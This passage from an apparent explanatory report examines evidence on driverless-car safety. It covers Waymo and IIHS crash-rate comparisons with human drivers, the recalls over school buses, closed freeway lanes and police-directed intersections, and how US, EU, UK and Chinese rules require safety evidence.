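Both rates also depend on the same model of human driving. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins is a third of what it should be, however many tests the engineer runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator that predicts crashes well for one driving policy may not do so for another, because a new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones.

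Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, instead choose test cases from a very large study of recorded driving. Their selection must represent ordinary traffic and include high-risk cases. This keeps the test closer to what people did, but recorded drivers can't react to the automated car.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

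Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can provide useful evidence about them sooner. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It acknowledges that this is too few to compare death rates, but publishes these figures for other outcomes, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
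| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A count this small depends partly on chance, so the true figure could be as high as about nine, which would still be a reduction of 85%.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference.

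The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, made an independent comparison with earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts, which people often don't report, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met that standard, including 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. If the researchers had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 52%, so its size depends on their judgement, but even a large error would not eliminate it.

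The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

Automated cars reduce some kinds of crash much more than others. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% less frequent than for human drivers, but front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% less frequent. The automated car is probably the one in front in most of the front-to-rear crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports from the IIHS study that driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of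 crash types without using mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Its results also suggest an especially large improvement at intersections.

The most common objection is that the human average, which includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, is too easy to beat. Streetsblog USA calls it far too low a bar. Nobody has reliable mileage figures for attentive, sober drivers, but if their injury rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

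Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo's benchmark isn't adjusted for the time of day. Some Waymo cars travel empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure, but crashes that deploy an airbag, which can happen in an empty car, fell by as much as injury crashes. Waymo supplies the mileage, even for the IIHS study. Other operators don't publish their mileage, so these rates don't measure how safe their cars are.

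The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, but it isn't evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. The injury rates are for the complete service, including its sensors, software and remote staff, and Waymo doesn't say how much any training method contributed.

### School buses and closed lanes

A car can also break an important traffic law many times without crashing, so crash rates don't include these violations. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm after first slowing or stopping for it. Waymo had already finished installing the remedy, a software update, in November.

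The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

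A distance rule such as RSS would not necessarily prevent these violations, because the lane beside a stopped bus can be empty just before a child steps into it. The car needs a separate rule that keeps it stopped, and engineers have to test that rule for as long as a bus may stand there.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones. The company then stopped using freeways nationwide, and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic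 Control*).

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for the same problem, after cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it could not have shown how the cars behaved on freeways.

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had been following the officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. A policy that acts only on its current sensor readings would have no record of the officer's instruction at that point, just as a signal agent that observes only queues can't tell how long a car has waited. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

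Claims Journal does not mention reinforcement learning in connection with either recall, and NHTSA is still investigating the causes of the school-bus violations. A perception error, a hand-written rule or a learned policy could produce the same behaviour. These events are therefore evidence about how companies test and repair driverless cars, not how they train them. Testing against trained adversarial traffic would probably not have revealed any of the three faults unless someone had thought to simulate school buses, lane closures and police officers.

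### Which rules require evidence before use

As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal requirement to prove that an automated driving system is safe before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, most of which cover equipment rather than driving decisions. A company whose vehicle departs from those standards, for example by omitting required controls, needs an exemption and must provide evidence of safety to get it. Otherwise, NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are in use, through investigations and recalls.

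States can be stricter. In California, a company must submit evidence about its system to get the permits required for driverless testing and for public use. The state can also restrict a service already in operation, as it did with the freeway ban.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires approval in advance. A manufacturer must document how it manages safety, and the authorities audit this and test the vehicle before approving the type. Member states still decide where such vehicles may operate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is more demanding than the average used in the crash comparisons. The government planned to implement the full system in 2027.

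Under a national pilot programme that began in November 2023, China also requires manufacturers to pass tests and a safety assessment before their automated vehicles may use public roads in limited areas. Cities license robotaxi services separately, usually in stages from supervised testing to paid rides without a driver.

A driving agent still needs monitoring after it is approved, because rare faults may appear only after millions of miles. US companies have to report crashes, but not how far their cars have driven or whether a person was supervising. Without this information, a regulator can't calculate a crash rate. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.
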